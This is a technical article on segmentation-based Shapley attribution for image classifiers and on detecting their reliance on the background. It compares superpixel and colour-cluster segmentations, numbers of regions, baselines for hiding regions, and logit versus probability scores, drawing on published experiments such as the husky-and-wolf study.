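# Segmentation-based Shapley attribution for image classifiers and the detection of background reliance

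## Image attribution and reliance on the background

Segmentation-based Shapley attribution measures which parts of an image raise or lower an image classifier's score for a class. An analyst divides the image into regions, hides them in different combinations, and uses the changes in the score to calculate how much each region contributed. Analysts can use the method to detect background reliance, the degree to which a trained classifier's output depends on the background. The background is everything in the image outside the object that the classifier should name, including the sky behind a bird or a copyright notice in the corner of the photo.

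A classifier can rely on the background and still have high test accuracy. Developers usually split one collection of photos at random into a training part and a test part, so any habit of the photographers appears in both. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to classify by position, which the ordinary test could not reveal because shape and position gave the same answers there.

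### What a classifier outputs and what a map adds

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. If a classifier with two classes gives a photo a logit of 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky", the probability of "wolf" is about 0.88. If hiding a patch of the photo lowers the "wolf" logit to 1.5 and leaves the "husky" logit unchanged, the probability falls to about 0.62. The patch clearly mattered, even though the predicted class is still "wolf".

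An attribution is a number that measures how much a part of the input raised or lowered the classifier's score for a class. An attribution map shows these numbers over the image, usually as colours. Each map is for one class, so one photo can have several maps. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a photo for which Google's Inception network returned "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. The map for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake understandable.

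Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, sort attribution methods into two families. Methods in the first hide parts of the image and observe how the output changes. Methods in the second calculate the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and need much less computation. Region-based Shapley attribution belongs to the first family.

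Analysts usually hide or show regions of an image rather than single pixels. A region is any set of pixels treated as one unit, and the most common kind is the superpixel, a small connected region of pixels with similar colour or texture. Hiding a single pixel changes almost nothing, because its neighbours carry nearly the same information. Single pixels also produce too many combinations of hidden and visible parts. Ten parts allow 1,024 combinations, while the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image allow a number with more than 15,000 digits. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that nobody can make sense of an explanation with thousands of contributing features.

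Explanations based on image regions cannot capture every reason for a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. Hinns and Martens add that a map shows where the important pixels are, but not whether their colour, their texture or the kind of thing they depict made the difference.

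### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration of background reliance comes from the same 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a flawed classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, trained on image features from an early layer of the pretrained Inception network. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

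The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each first saw ten photos with the classifier's answers and no explanation. Eight answers were right, but a wolf without snow was misclassified as a husky, and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. Then they saw the same photos with superpixel maps and answered again. The map for the misclassified husky showed the patches of snow that had pushed the score towards "wolf" and greyed out everything else, including the dog. The maps came from LIME, a method introduced in the same paper as the experiment, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's scores for partly greyed-out copies of a photo. Three independent evaluators read the students' answers and decided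 by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The bias in this demonstration was planted and about as strong as possible, since snow separated the training classes perfectly. The sample was small. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing maps, so some of the change may come from a second look at the photos. Nearly half of the students had already named snow before seeing the maps, based on the classifier's two mistakes.

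In a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also trained classifiers on planted cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, a blurred background). They recruited 200 participants and warned only one group about possible misleading cues. Without the warning, none of the explanation methods helped people notice that the classifier relied on the cue. With the warning, the only method that helped was one that tests for a concept named in advance, and it helped only with visible cues. Attribution maps did not help either group. These maps were based on gradients, so the result does not carry over directly to Shapley values for regions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. The students in the husky experiment had an easy task because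 snow is easy to recognise. Adding up the attribution outside the object avoids part of the difficulty with unknown cues, because the analyst need not guess beforehand which part of the background matters.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described an accidental bias in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photos for an image recognition contest. About a fifth of its horse photos have a watermark in the lower left corner, according to the summary in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), and a classifier that had learned to recognise horses by the watermark failed once the researchers removed it. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisers and contestants had overlooked the watermarks for many years.

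### Four claims about the background

The statement that a classifier "relies on the background" can stand for any of four claims:

- The background predicts the class in the data.
- The trained model uses the background.
- The model could succeed on the background alone.
- Using the background hurts accuracy in new settings.

They need different evidence, and one can hold without the next.

Whether the background predicts the class depends on the collection of images. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped photos from ImageNet, the large labelled collection on which many classifiers are trained, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They removed the objects and trained models on what was left. These models reached about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the class. An ordinary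 classifier, trained on images that include the objects, might still not use this information.

Ordinary classifiers use the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photos and pasted them into scenes that had originally held objects of other classes, from closely related to remote. In all 35 models, average accuracy fell as the scene became less related to the object, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and least related scenes, though it rose for a minority of scenes, more often human-made environments. Accuracy was also about 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds than for objects in their original photos. An attribution map gives evidence about whether a classifier uses the background in a single image.

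Classifying an image correctly from its background alone is a stronger property than using the background. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object and filled the hole with generated scenery, six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average. With a thousand possible classes, that is far above chance but far too low for a working classifier. The fill matters because blacking out an animal leaves an animal-shaped hole, which *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) identifies as a leak of information about the object. The older experiments of Xiao and colleagues show more clearly that a background can influence many decisions without being enough to make them. Their ImageNet-trained models scored only 12–21% on backgrounds alone, compared with 11% for guessing, yet the same models lost 6 to 14 points when an object was moved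 from a background typical of its class to a random one.

The claim that background reliance causes errors in new settings matters most in practice, but it is hard to establish. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photos from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. It got 19% of photos wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. Memorised scenery could explain this gap, but a classifier trained and tested on crops around the animals also did worse at new locations, with its error rate rising from 8% to 20%. Because crops still contain some scenery and lighting also changes with location, the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the background.

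The CounterAnimal photos raise the same difficulty, since those with rare backgrounds are probably harder in other ways as well. They show animals in usual and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and, as *SwordBench* (2026) describes, on grass. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) measured accuracies of 87.3% on the usual backgrounds and 71.6% on the rare ones for ConvNeXt, a standard image network, and 92.0% and 82.4% for SigLIP2, a model trained on images with text. When they cropped the photos to the animal, ConvNeXt's gap shrank from about 16 points to about 12. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise found that a gap persists in CLIP models, which also learn from images and text, after greying out the background and cropping.

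### Shortcuts and legitimate context

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Grass is the standard example. Most photographed cows stand on it, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

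Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how researchers make this judgment in practice. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Machine learning researchers seldom apply that test. They object to a cue because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm. One of these objections can apply to a cue when another does not. Bright moonlight does not cause large tides, but both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides from moonlight quite well. The definition of a shortcut used here depends on whether the cue keeps working, so moonlight is not a shortcut.

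Classifiers can legitimately use the background to identify mushrooms, because many species grow only in certain surroundings. A mycologist would look at the soil and the trees too. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photos, Janouskova and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt trained on crops scored 45.0%, against 47.6% for one that used whole photos. BioCLIP, a model for biological images, fell from 18.6% to 13.6% when it received only the crops. The researchers suggest habitat as a reason, but they also say that their software located mushrooms less precisely than other objects, which may account for part of the loss.

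The same collection contains a clear example of a shortcut. The earlier paper *Segment to Recognize Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) reports a photo of a mushroom whose species the model identified correctly, and with high confidence, from the background alone. The likely reason was a hand in the picture, together with a training photo taken from almost the same viewpoint in another year. Forest floor and hand both lie outside the mushroom, so a score for background reliance counts them alike. Distinguishing them requires knowing where people will use the classifier and which cues will still be reliable there.

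### The procedure in outline

The analyst first divides the image into regions, either superpixels or colour clusters (all pixels of similar colour, wherever they lie). She then hides many combinations of regions, replacing each hidden region with a baseline such as black, grey, blur, noise or a generated fill, and records the classifier's score for each combination. From these scores she computes each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, taken over all orders in which the regions could be revealed. With more than a few regions, she estimates this value, often with KernelSHAP. She then uses a mask of the object's pixels to calculate the object share and the background share, which are the fractions of the total positive attribution inside and outside the object. Finally, she changes the background and checks whether the classifier's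 prediction changes as expected from the attributions.

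## Dividing an image into superpixels or colour clusters

Shapley values give one number per region, so the way the analyst divides the image limits what she can find out. If one region contains both a bird's foot and the branch under it, she learns only what they contribute together. To measure background reliance, she needs regions whose borders follow the outline of the object. They must also be small enough to separate a minor background cue from its surroundings, but few enough that she can test many combinations of them.

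Most analysts use ready-made segmentation algorithms that group pixels by colour and position, without information about the object or the classifier. *Bilateral K-Means for Superpixel Computation (the SLIC Method)* describes the usual result as an over-segmentation "without any semantic inference". The algorithm cuts the image into more pieces than there are objects, and a piece may not correspond to anything a person would name.

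### SLIC

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, adapted it from k-means, a standard way of sorting points into K groups. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. In SLIC the points are pixels with five coordinates, three for colour (l, a and b in the CIELAB colour system) and two for position. The algorithm has five steps:

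1. Place K centres on a regular grid. In an image of N pixels, the spacing is S = √(N/K). For a 224 by 224 image and K = 50, this is √(50,176/50), or about 32 pixels. A grid with this spacing has room for seven rows of seven, which makes 49 centres.
2. Move each centre to the point where colour changes least among the 3 by 3 pixels around it. This keeps centres off edges and noisy pixels.
3. Compare each centre with the pixels in a square of side 2S around it, about 63 pixels here, and assign every pixel to the centre at the smallest distance D.
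4. Recalculate each centre as the average colour and position of its pixels, then return to step 3. Achanta and colleagues found ten rounds sufficient for most images.
5. Clean up. Some pixels end up cut off from the main body of their region, and the algorithm gives these stray pieces to a region next to them.

The distance D combines the colour difference d_c with the spatial difference d_s, both ordinary straight-line distances:

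D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

Dividing by S makes distances comparable between large and small regions. The compactness weight m sets how much position counts relative to colour. Its default is 10, and the useful range is 1 to 40.

Suppose S is 32 and a pixel lies between two centres, 8 pixels from one and 24 from the other. Its colour differs from the nearer centre's by 12 and from the farther centre's by 3. With m = 10, the distances are 12.3 and 8.1, so the pixel joins the farther region, whose colour it nearly shares. With m = 20, the distances are 13.0 and 15.3, so it joins the nearer region. Raising m therefore changes the regions from ragged shapes that follow colour edges to compact, almost square ones.

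Published settings vary. DIANNA's *kernelshap_image*, which runs KernelSHAP on images, requests 100 SLIC regions with compactness 10 by default. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) used 250 regions, and Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues started from 300 in *SWAG*. SLIC can return fewer regions than requested, so the number obtained is the one to report.

### Regions that straddle the object's edge

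Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC's borders with outlines that people had drawn on 300 photos. They used two measures. Boundary recall is the fraction of the hand-drawn edges that lie within two pixels of a region border. Under-segmentation error measures how far regions leak across the hand-drawn edges:

U = (1/N) · [ Σ_i Σ_j |s_j| − N ]

Here |s_j| is the size of region j in pixels. The inner sum runs over the regions that have more than 5% of their pixels inside hand-drawn area i. A region counts once for each area it overlaps by that much, so U is the share of the image covered by regions that straddle areas, with extra weight for any that overlap three or more.

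| About 500 regions per photo | Boundary recall | Under-segmentation error |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Felzenszwalb's graph method | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Quickshift | 0.79 | 0.20 |

Even with 500 regions, straddling regions covered up to about a fifth of each photo. Shapley studies often use 50 or 100 regions, which are larger, so the straddling ones cover more of the photo. For example, a square object 100 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image touches 16 squares of a 32-pixel grid if its edges lie 14 pixels inside the outermost squares it touches. Only four of those squares lie wholly inside the object. The other twelve contain 5,904 pixels of object and 6,384 pixels of background. SLIC does better than the grid wherever the colour changes at the object's edge, because its region borders follow the change.

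Before running the classifier, the analyst can check for regions that mix object and background. She lays the object mask over the regions and calculates what fraction of the object's pixels share a region with a substantial amount of background. If the fraction is high, she can raise K or lower m. Achanta and colleagues found that lowering m below 10 raised SLIC's boundary recall above that of Felzenszwalb's method. Some regions will still be mixed, and she has to decide how to divide their credit when she scores the map.

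### Colour clusters

K-means on colour alone ignores pixel position. It is equivalent to SLIC with the compactness weight m set to zero, every pixel compared with every centre, and no final step to merge stray pieces into their neighbours. In a photo of a brown horse in a field, one cluster might hold the grass, another the sky, and a third the horse together with the fence posts and a patch of bare earth.

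Colour clustering fails when the object is the same colour as its surroundings. A green frog on a green leaf falls into the same cluster as the leaf, so every combination of visible and hidden clusters shows both or hides both. This cluster could have the same Shapley value for a classifier that recognised the frog as for one that recognised only the leaf, and no later step can tell the two classifiers apart. Splitting the cluster into connected pieces doesn't help, because the frog touches the leaf. A larger K might separate two slightly different greens, but it may just as well separate the sunlit half of the frog from the shaded half. SLIC may also miss the frog's outline, but its regions stay about 32 pixels wide, so if the frog is large enough, some will lie wholly on the frog and others wholly on the leaf.

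Colour clusters are still useful when the object's colours differ clearly from the background's, because a handful of clusters can then separate the two well. Eight clusters allow only 256 combinations, few enough to run the classifier on all of them and calculate exact Shapley values, while 50 superpixels allow more than 10¹⁵. Clusters also suit a cue that appears in several separate places, such as snow between tree trunks. If any one patch of snow is enough for the classifier, hiding a single patch changes little, whereas hiding the whole cluster removes all the snow.

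In *A Clustering-based Approach for Interpreting Black-box Models*, Ferragina and Nisticò (2024) showed the benefit of scattered regions in a small experiment. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 9s, with chequered patches planted at the bottom left and top right of training images as a cue. Their method, CLAIM, changes each pixel slightly, records how the output responds, and runs k-means on these responses. It put both patches into one cluster, which exactly matched the pixels with large weights in the model (precision and recall of 1.00). LIME's segmentation put the patches into different regions. Its top-ranked region contained most of the important pixels (recall 0.82), but they made up only 7% of the highlighted area. The experiment supports scattered regions more than it supports grouping by colour, because CLAIM groups pixels by their effect on the model.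 A linear model on tiny grey digits is also about the easiest case for CLAIM.

### Other ways to divide an image

Quickshift uses the same colour and position coordinates as SLIC but does not fix the number of regions. It estimates how densely other pixels surround each pixel in this space and links each pixel to the nearest one with a higher density. It then removes links longer than a set limit, and each group of pixels that remains linked forms a region. A photo with a lot of fine texture can break into a large number of fragments.

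The graph method of Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher starts with every pixel as its own region. It goes through pairs of neighbouring pixels from most to least similar and merges their two regions if the pixels' colour difference is no larger than the variation already inside each region plus an allowance k/|C|, where |C| is the region's size. The allowance shrinks as regions grow, so two large regions merge only if the colour difference is below or barely above the variation inside each of them. A smooth sky tends to become one region, while a busy area tends to become many.

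Otsu thresholding turns the image into two regions, one dark and one bright. For each possible brightness threshold, the algorithm calculates

w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the fractions of pixels below and above the threshold and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average brightnesses. It picks the threshold that makes this product largest. The result is useful when a bright object lies on a dark ground. In an ordinary photo, each of the two regions usually contains parts of the object and parts of the background.

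A square grid needs no segmentation algorithm. Its borders don't follow the image's content, but its regions are the same in every image, so an analyst can average each square's attribution over many photos. This would make a watermark in a fixed corner stand out.

All of these methods divide the image without using the classifier. Hartley and colleagues object that the classifier may treat the two sides of a colour border alike. They added a gradient term to SLIC's distance, so that pixels with similar influence on the output tend to be grouped together. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) instead clusters the classifier's activations, the intermediate values that its layers calculate for each part of the image. The method takes activations from several layers, enlarges them to the same size, rescales them so that layers with many channels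 do not dominate, and runs k-means on the result, typically with K = 5. Shallow layers give regions that follow visible edges, and deeper layers give more abstract ones. In a photo of a car with a person beside it, networks trained on STL-10, which has no class for people, gave regions that covered both the person and the car's wheels.

Boubekki and colleagues tested these regions by averaging existing attribution maps over them, without calculating Shapley values. For a common gradient-based map, they drew a box around the highlighted area and checked how often it overlapped the true box around a bird by at least 70%. This happened in 9.9% of photos with the original map, 11.0% after averaging over SLIC regions, and 31.0% after averaging over activation-based regions. Regions that fit the bird help to separate object from background, but a better fit does not make a map more accurate in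 showing which parts of the image the classifier used.

Activation-based regions can also make background reliance harder to detect. When Boubekki and colleagues clustered activations from all the bird photos in the training set, one cluster contained heads, tails, eyes and, in one photo, a watermark. An analyst who used that cluster as a single region would hide parts of the bird and the watermark together. Splitting each cluster into connected pieces can prevent this.

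| Method | Input | Settings | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | Colour and position | Number of regions, compactness | Arbitrary tiles in uniform areas such as water; small details merge with their surroundings |
| Colour k-means | Colour | Number of clusters | Object and similarly coloured background in one cluster; result varies with the random start |
| Quickshift | Colour and position | Kernel size, maximum distance | Unpredictable number of regions, often many fragments |
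| Felzenszwalb | Colour differences between neighbours | Scale, minimum size | Very uneven sizes; regions spent on details such as a car's door handle |
| Otsu | Brightness | None | Only two regions, each often a mixture of object and background |
| Square grid | Image size | Rows and columns | Borders cut across the object |
| Activation clusters | The classifier's activations | Layers, number of clusters | Needs access to the network; can join object and shortcut; result varies with the random start |

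Other approaches arrange regions in trees, take them from the Segment Anything model, or use shapes found by brightness.

### Effects of the method on faithfulness

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier by hiding or revealing parts of the image in order of attribution. The deletion score is the average class probability as parts are removed, starting with the highest-ranked, and lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as parts are added to a blank image in the same order, and higher is better.

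In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) ran the broadest comparison that includes Shapley values. They explained the top prediction of three convolutional networks for 1,000 ImageNet photos, combining different segmentations, sampling schemes and attribution formulas into more than 300 procedures. The two segmentations, a 7 by 7 grid and SLIC with 49 centres, produced nearly equal numbers of regions. Their score is the average class probability when the least important pixels are removed first, minus the average when the most important are removed first.

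With KernelSHAP, this score was 14.6 percentage points for the grid and 17.5 for SLIC, and with LIME it was 15.0 and 17.4. KernelSHAP, LIME and two simpler formulas differed by at most 1.2 points on the same segmentation, so the shape of the regions mattered more than the formula. The number of combinations tested mattered more than either. KernelSHAP's average score rose from 6.8 with 50 random combinations to 24.0 with 4,000 or more. Pihlgren and Främling used regions whose edges faded gradually into the replacement colour, so the advantage of SLIC might differ with the hard edges that most software uses.

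Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, also found that superpixels work better than squares, in their case for gradient maps, which involve neither LIME nor Shapley values. On 200 ImageNet photos, they averaged each map over the same number of superpixels, square patches or random groups of pixels. For the simplest gradient map, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 13.8%, 21.4% and 23.0% respectively, and the insertion scores (higher is better) were 62.9%, 58.0% and 42.9%. Superpixels also beat squares on both scores for the three other gradient methods they tried, though sometimes narrowly on insertion. The choice of superpixel algorithm seemed to make little difference, but their evidence for this is mainly example maps.

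*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) compared KernelSHAP on about 50 SLIC regions with KernelSHAP on Otsu's two-way division. SLIC scored better on both measures in all five image collections, with results averaged over three classifiers (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny).

| KernelSHAP on | SLIC insertion | Otsu insertion | SLIC deletion | Otsu deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
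| ImageNet photos | 0.736 | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.406 |
| Galaxy images | 0.776 | 0.656 | 0.138 | 0.280 |
| Satellite images | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.364 | 0.492 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.337 | 0.591 |
| Tissue images | 0.445 | 0.407 | 0.157 | 0.377 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues blame Otsu's coarse division. However, the comparison changes both the segmentation method and the number of regions, since SLIC had about 25 times as many. The scores also favour fine divisions. With only two regions, the attribution cannot rank the pixels within each region, so they appear or disappear in an arbitrary order. The result is a good reason not to use Otsu on ordinary photos, but it does not show how well a brightness-based method would do with 50 regions.

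Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, did hold the number of regions roughly constant, at about 21 per image, but tested only LIME. They explained an EfficientNet's predictions on 100 ImageNet photos, using 256 partly hidden copies of each photo. Each explanation consisted of up to three top regions. They counted how often the prediction stayed the same when only these regions were visible, and how often hiding them changed it. They also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 of the photos from 1 to 5. Watershed, the fourth algorithm they compared, grows regions outward from markers until they meet.

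| LIME with about 21 regions | Prediction kept (of 100) | Prediction changed (of 100) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

Quickshift ranked last in every column. The other three methods had similar scores. People's preferences did not match the results of the tests on the network. Regions from Segment Anything scored higher than all four methods on most tests.

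### Effects of the number of regions

KernelSHAP and LIME both estimate one coefficient per region from a limited number of partly hidden images. Adding regions without adding images therefore makes the estimates noisier. DIANNA's default is 2,048 images plus two per region, which gives about 43 images per region for 50 regions and about 10 for 250. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* used 5,000 images for its 250 regions, or 20 per region. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats this trade-off as a general limit on how finely one can divide an image for a given number of classifier runs. Its image experiment used linear regression and an artificial scoring function with a known answer, not Shapley values for a real classifier.

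In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of regions affects the stability of LIME explanations for scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents, and tested superpixels, grids, the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and mixed versions in which a grid divides the space between the boxes. To measure stability, they repeated each explanation with new random samples and calculated the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 when every run puts the regions in the same order.

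| LIME on documents | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and 4 by 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 10 by 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Text boxes and 30 by 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Agreement fell steadily as the grid between the text boxes became finer. Knab and colleagues found that, with the number of regions held equal, the average spread of LIME's coefficients over 16 runs was almost the same for all four algorithms (0.011 or 0.012). The number of regions thus seems to matter more for stability than the algorithm does. Stability does not prove that a division is sensible, since the most stable explanations in the table come from 16 squares that ignore the page's layout. Quickshift's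 insertion and deletion scores are nearly equal, which suggests that its ranking of regions carried almost no information about the classifier.

Telnoff and colleagues also examined a shortcut in RVL-CDIP, a printed identification code that appears on many documents and reveals their class. Earlier studies had found that classifiers use it. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The comparison favours text boxes somewhat, because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 documents by the text-box result and do not report how often SLIC found a code that text boxes missed.

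Telnoff and colleagues attribute the low ranks to SLIC merging the code with the blank paper around it. Merging alone should not hide a shortcut, because masking the merged region still removes the code. SLIC may have split some codes between regions, so that masking one part left enough of the code visible for the classifier to use. Noise from fitting many regions could also have lowered the code's rank. Splitting should affect Shapley values less, because their calculation includes combinations in which all the parts are hidden, but none of these studies measured this effect.

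Merging does more harm when a small background cue shares a region with part of the object, because the map then shows the credit in the wrong place. A caption 40 pixels wide and 10 high covers 400 pixels, while the average region in a 224 by 224 image covers about 1,000 at K = 50. Regions of the caption's size would require K of about 125, and DIANNA's default would then provide about 18 partly hidden images per region. Gong and colleagues got their best balance between stability and faithfulness with 1,000 to 2,000 regions, but they used gradient maps, which need no partly hidden images. For KernelSHAP with 1,000 regions, DIANNA's default would provide about four such images per region.

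## Hiding a region from the classifier

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an analyst can't leave a region out and must replace its pixels with baseline values. Every Shapley value depends on the choice of baseline, and a poor choice can hide background reliance or falsely suggest it.

### The masked image

Let N be the set of all regions and S the set that stays visible. The masked image x_S keeps the original pixels x in the regions of S and has baseline pixels b everywhere else. The value function is the classifier's score for the chosen class y on this image:

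v(S) = f_y(x_S)

*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) specifies that the class stays the same for all combinations of visible regions. If only the grass in a photo of a cow is visible, v(S) is still the score for "cow", even if the classifier ranks "golf ball" first. The score of the intact photo is v(N), and the score with every region replaced by the baseline is v(∅). The Shapley values of all regions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they explain the difference in score between the photo and the baseline image.

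A region that already matches the baseline gets no credit, because the masked image is the same whether or not the region is in S, so revealing it never changes the score. Suppose a classifier recognises owls partly by the night sky behind them. The sky's pixels have a brightness of about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a black baseline lowers them to 0, so the score hardly changes and the map gives the sky almost no credit. A grey baseline makes the night sky look more like an overcast day, and the same sky could then get a lot of credit. A white baseline can miss reliance on snow for the same reason that a black one misses reliance on the night sky.

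Pixels that belong to no region cannot receive a Shapley value. Prabhakaran and colleagues use shapes found by brightness as their regions, and pixels outside all the shapes stay visible in every masked image. To score the background fully, the analyst needs regions that cover the whole image.

### Logit, probability or log-odds

The score can be the logit or the probability, and the two can give different maps. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a photo a logit of 10 for "cow" and 2 for "horse". Hiding the grass lowers the "cow" logit to 6, and hiding the cow's head as well lowers it to 2, while the "horse" logit stays at 2. Each step lowers the "cow" logit by 4, but the probability of "cow" falls from 0.9997 to 0.98 in the first step and to 0.50 in the second. When the classifier is nearly certain, losing a cue barely changes the probability. Shapley values also include combinations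 in which the head is hidden first, so the grass would still receive credit, but the amount would depend on how confident the classifier was.

A class's logit avoids this compression but doesn't account for the other classes. If hiding a region lowers both logits by 4, the probabilities stay the same, but the drop in the "cow" logit makes the hidden region look important. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both problems. With two classes, they equal the difference between the logits, which is 8, 4 and 0 in the example. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) and *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) use log-odds, while Prabhakaran and colleagues use the logit.

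### Black, grey and mean colours

Black is the simplest baseline. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023), which applies Shapley values to object detectors, assumes that a black image carries no information. It uses a fixed baseline because an average over other images would depend on the dataset. The usual argument for black is that inputs near zero are neutral in a simple model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) objects that the choice is still arbitrary if the model adds constants to its inputs or if only part of the image is black. Black can also be evidence, for example of night or deep shadow.

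Many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before running the classifier. Setting a region's pixels to zero after this step fills the region with that average colour, usually a dull grey, rather than black.

Filling a region with mid-grey changes each pixel's brightness by at most half the full range. However, it barely changes regions that are already close to mid-grey, as fog, concrete and tarmac can be, just as black barely changes a night sky. Grey patches also add edges, which Ren and colleagues warn can form new patterns.

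The image's mean colour matches its overall brightness, but as a fill it is biased toward the object whenever the background covers most of the picture. If a sky of brightness 200 covers 90% of a photo and a bird of brightness 50 covers the rest, the mean is 185, so hiding the sky changes its pixels by 15, while hiding the bird changes its pixels by 135. The dataset's mean colour does not have this inherent bias, though it can still happen to match a particular background.

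In medical images, missing or dark tissue can be a sign of disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) therefore adds a baseline that gives each pixel its average value over all healthy training images. This baseline requires each organ to be in the same place in every image, so it would not work for ordinary photos.

### Blur and noise

Blurring a region removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour, so it hides the region only if the classifier needs that detail. Jain and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photos heavily and found that they could still roughly tell what the photos showed. Blur is a particularly bad choice for smooth backgrounds. A meadow or a calm sea looks much the same after blurring, so a classifier that relies on the green or the blue would seem to ignore the background. The object usually loses more detail, so it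 gets more of the credit.

Random noise has no recognisable content and differs from almost any natural background, but it adds a strong fine texture that ordinary photos lack. It also makes the score depend on the random draw, so the analyst has to average over several draws or use the same noise throughout.

### Pixels from other images

Another option is to fill the hidden regions with the corresponding pixels of other photos and average the scores:

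v(S) = (1/m) · Σ_k f_y(x in the regions of S, x⁽ᵏ⁾ elsewhere)

Here x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᵐ⁾ are the other photos. Each combination now takes m runs of the classifier. The method treats the hidden and visible parts as independent, so it produces collages, such as a cow's head above a strip of kitchen floor.

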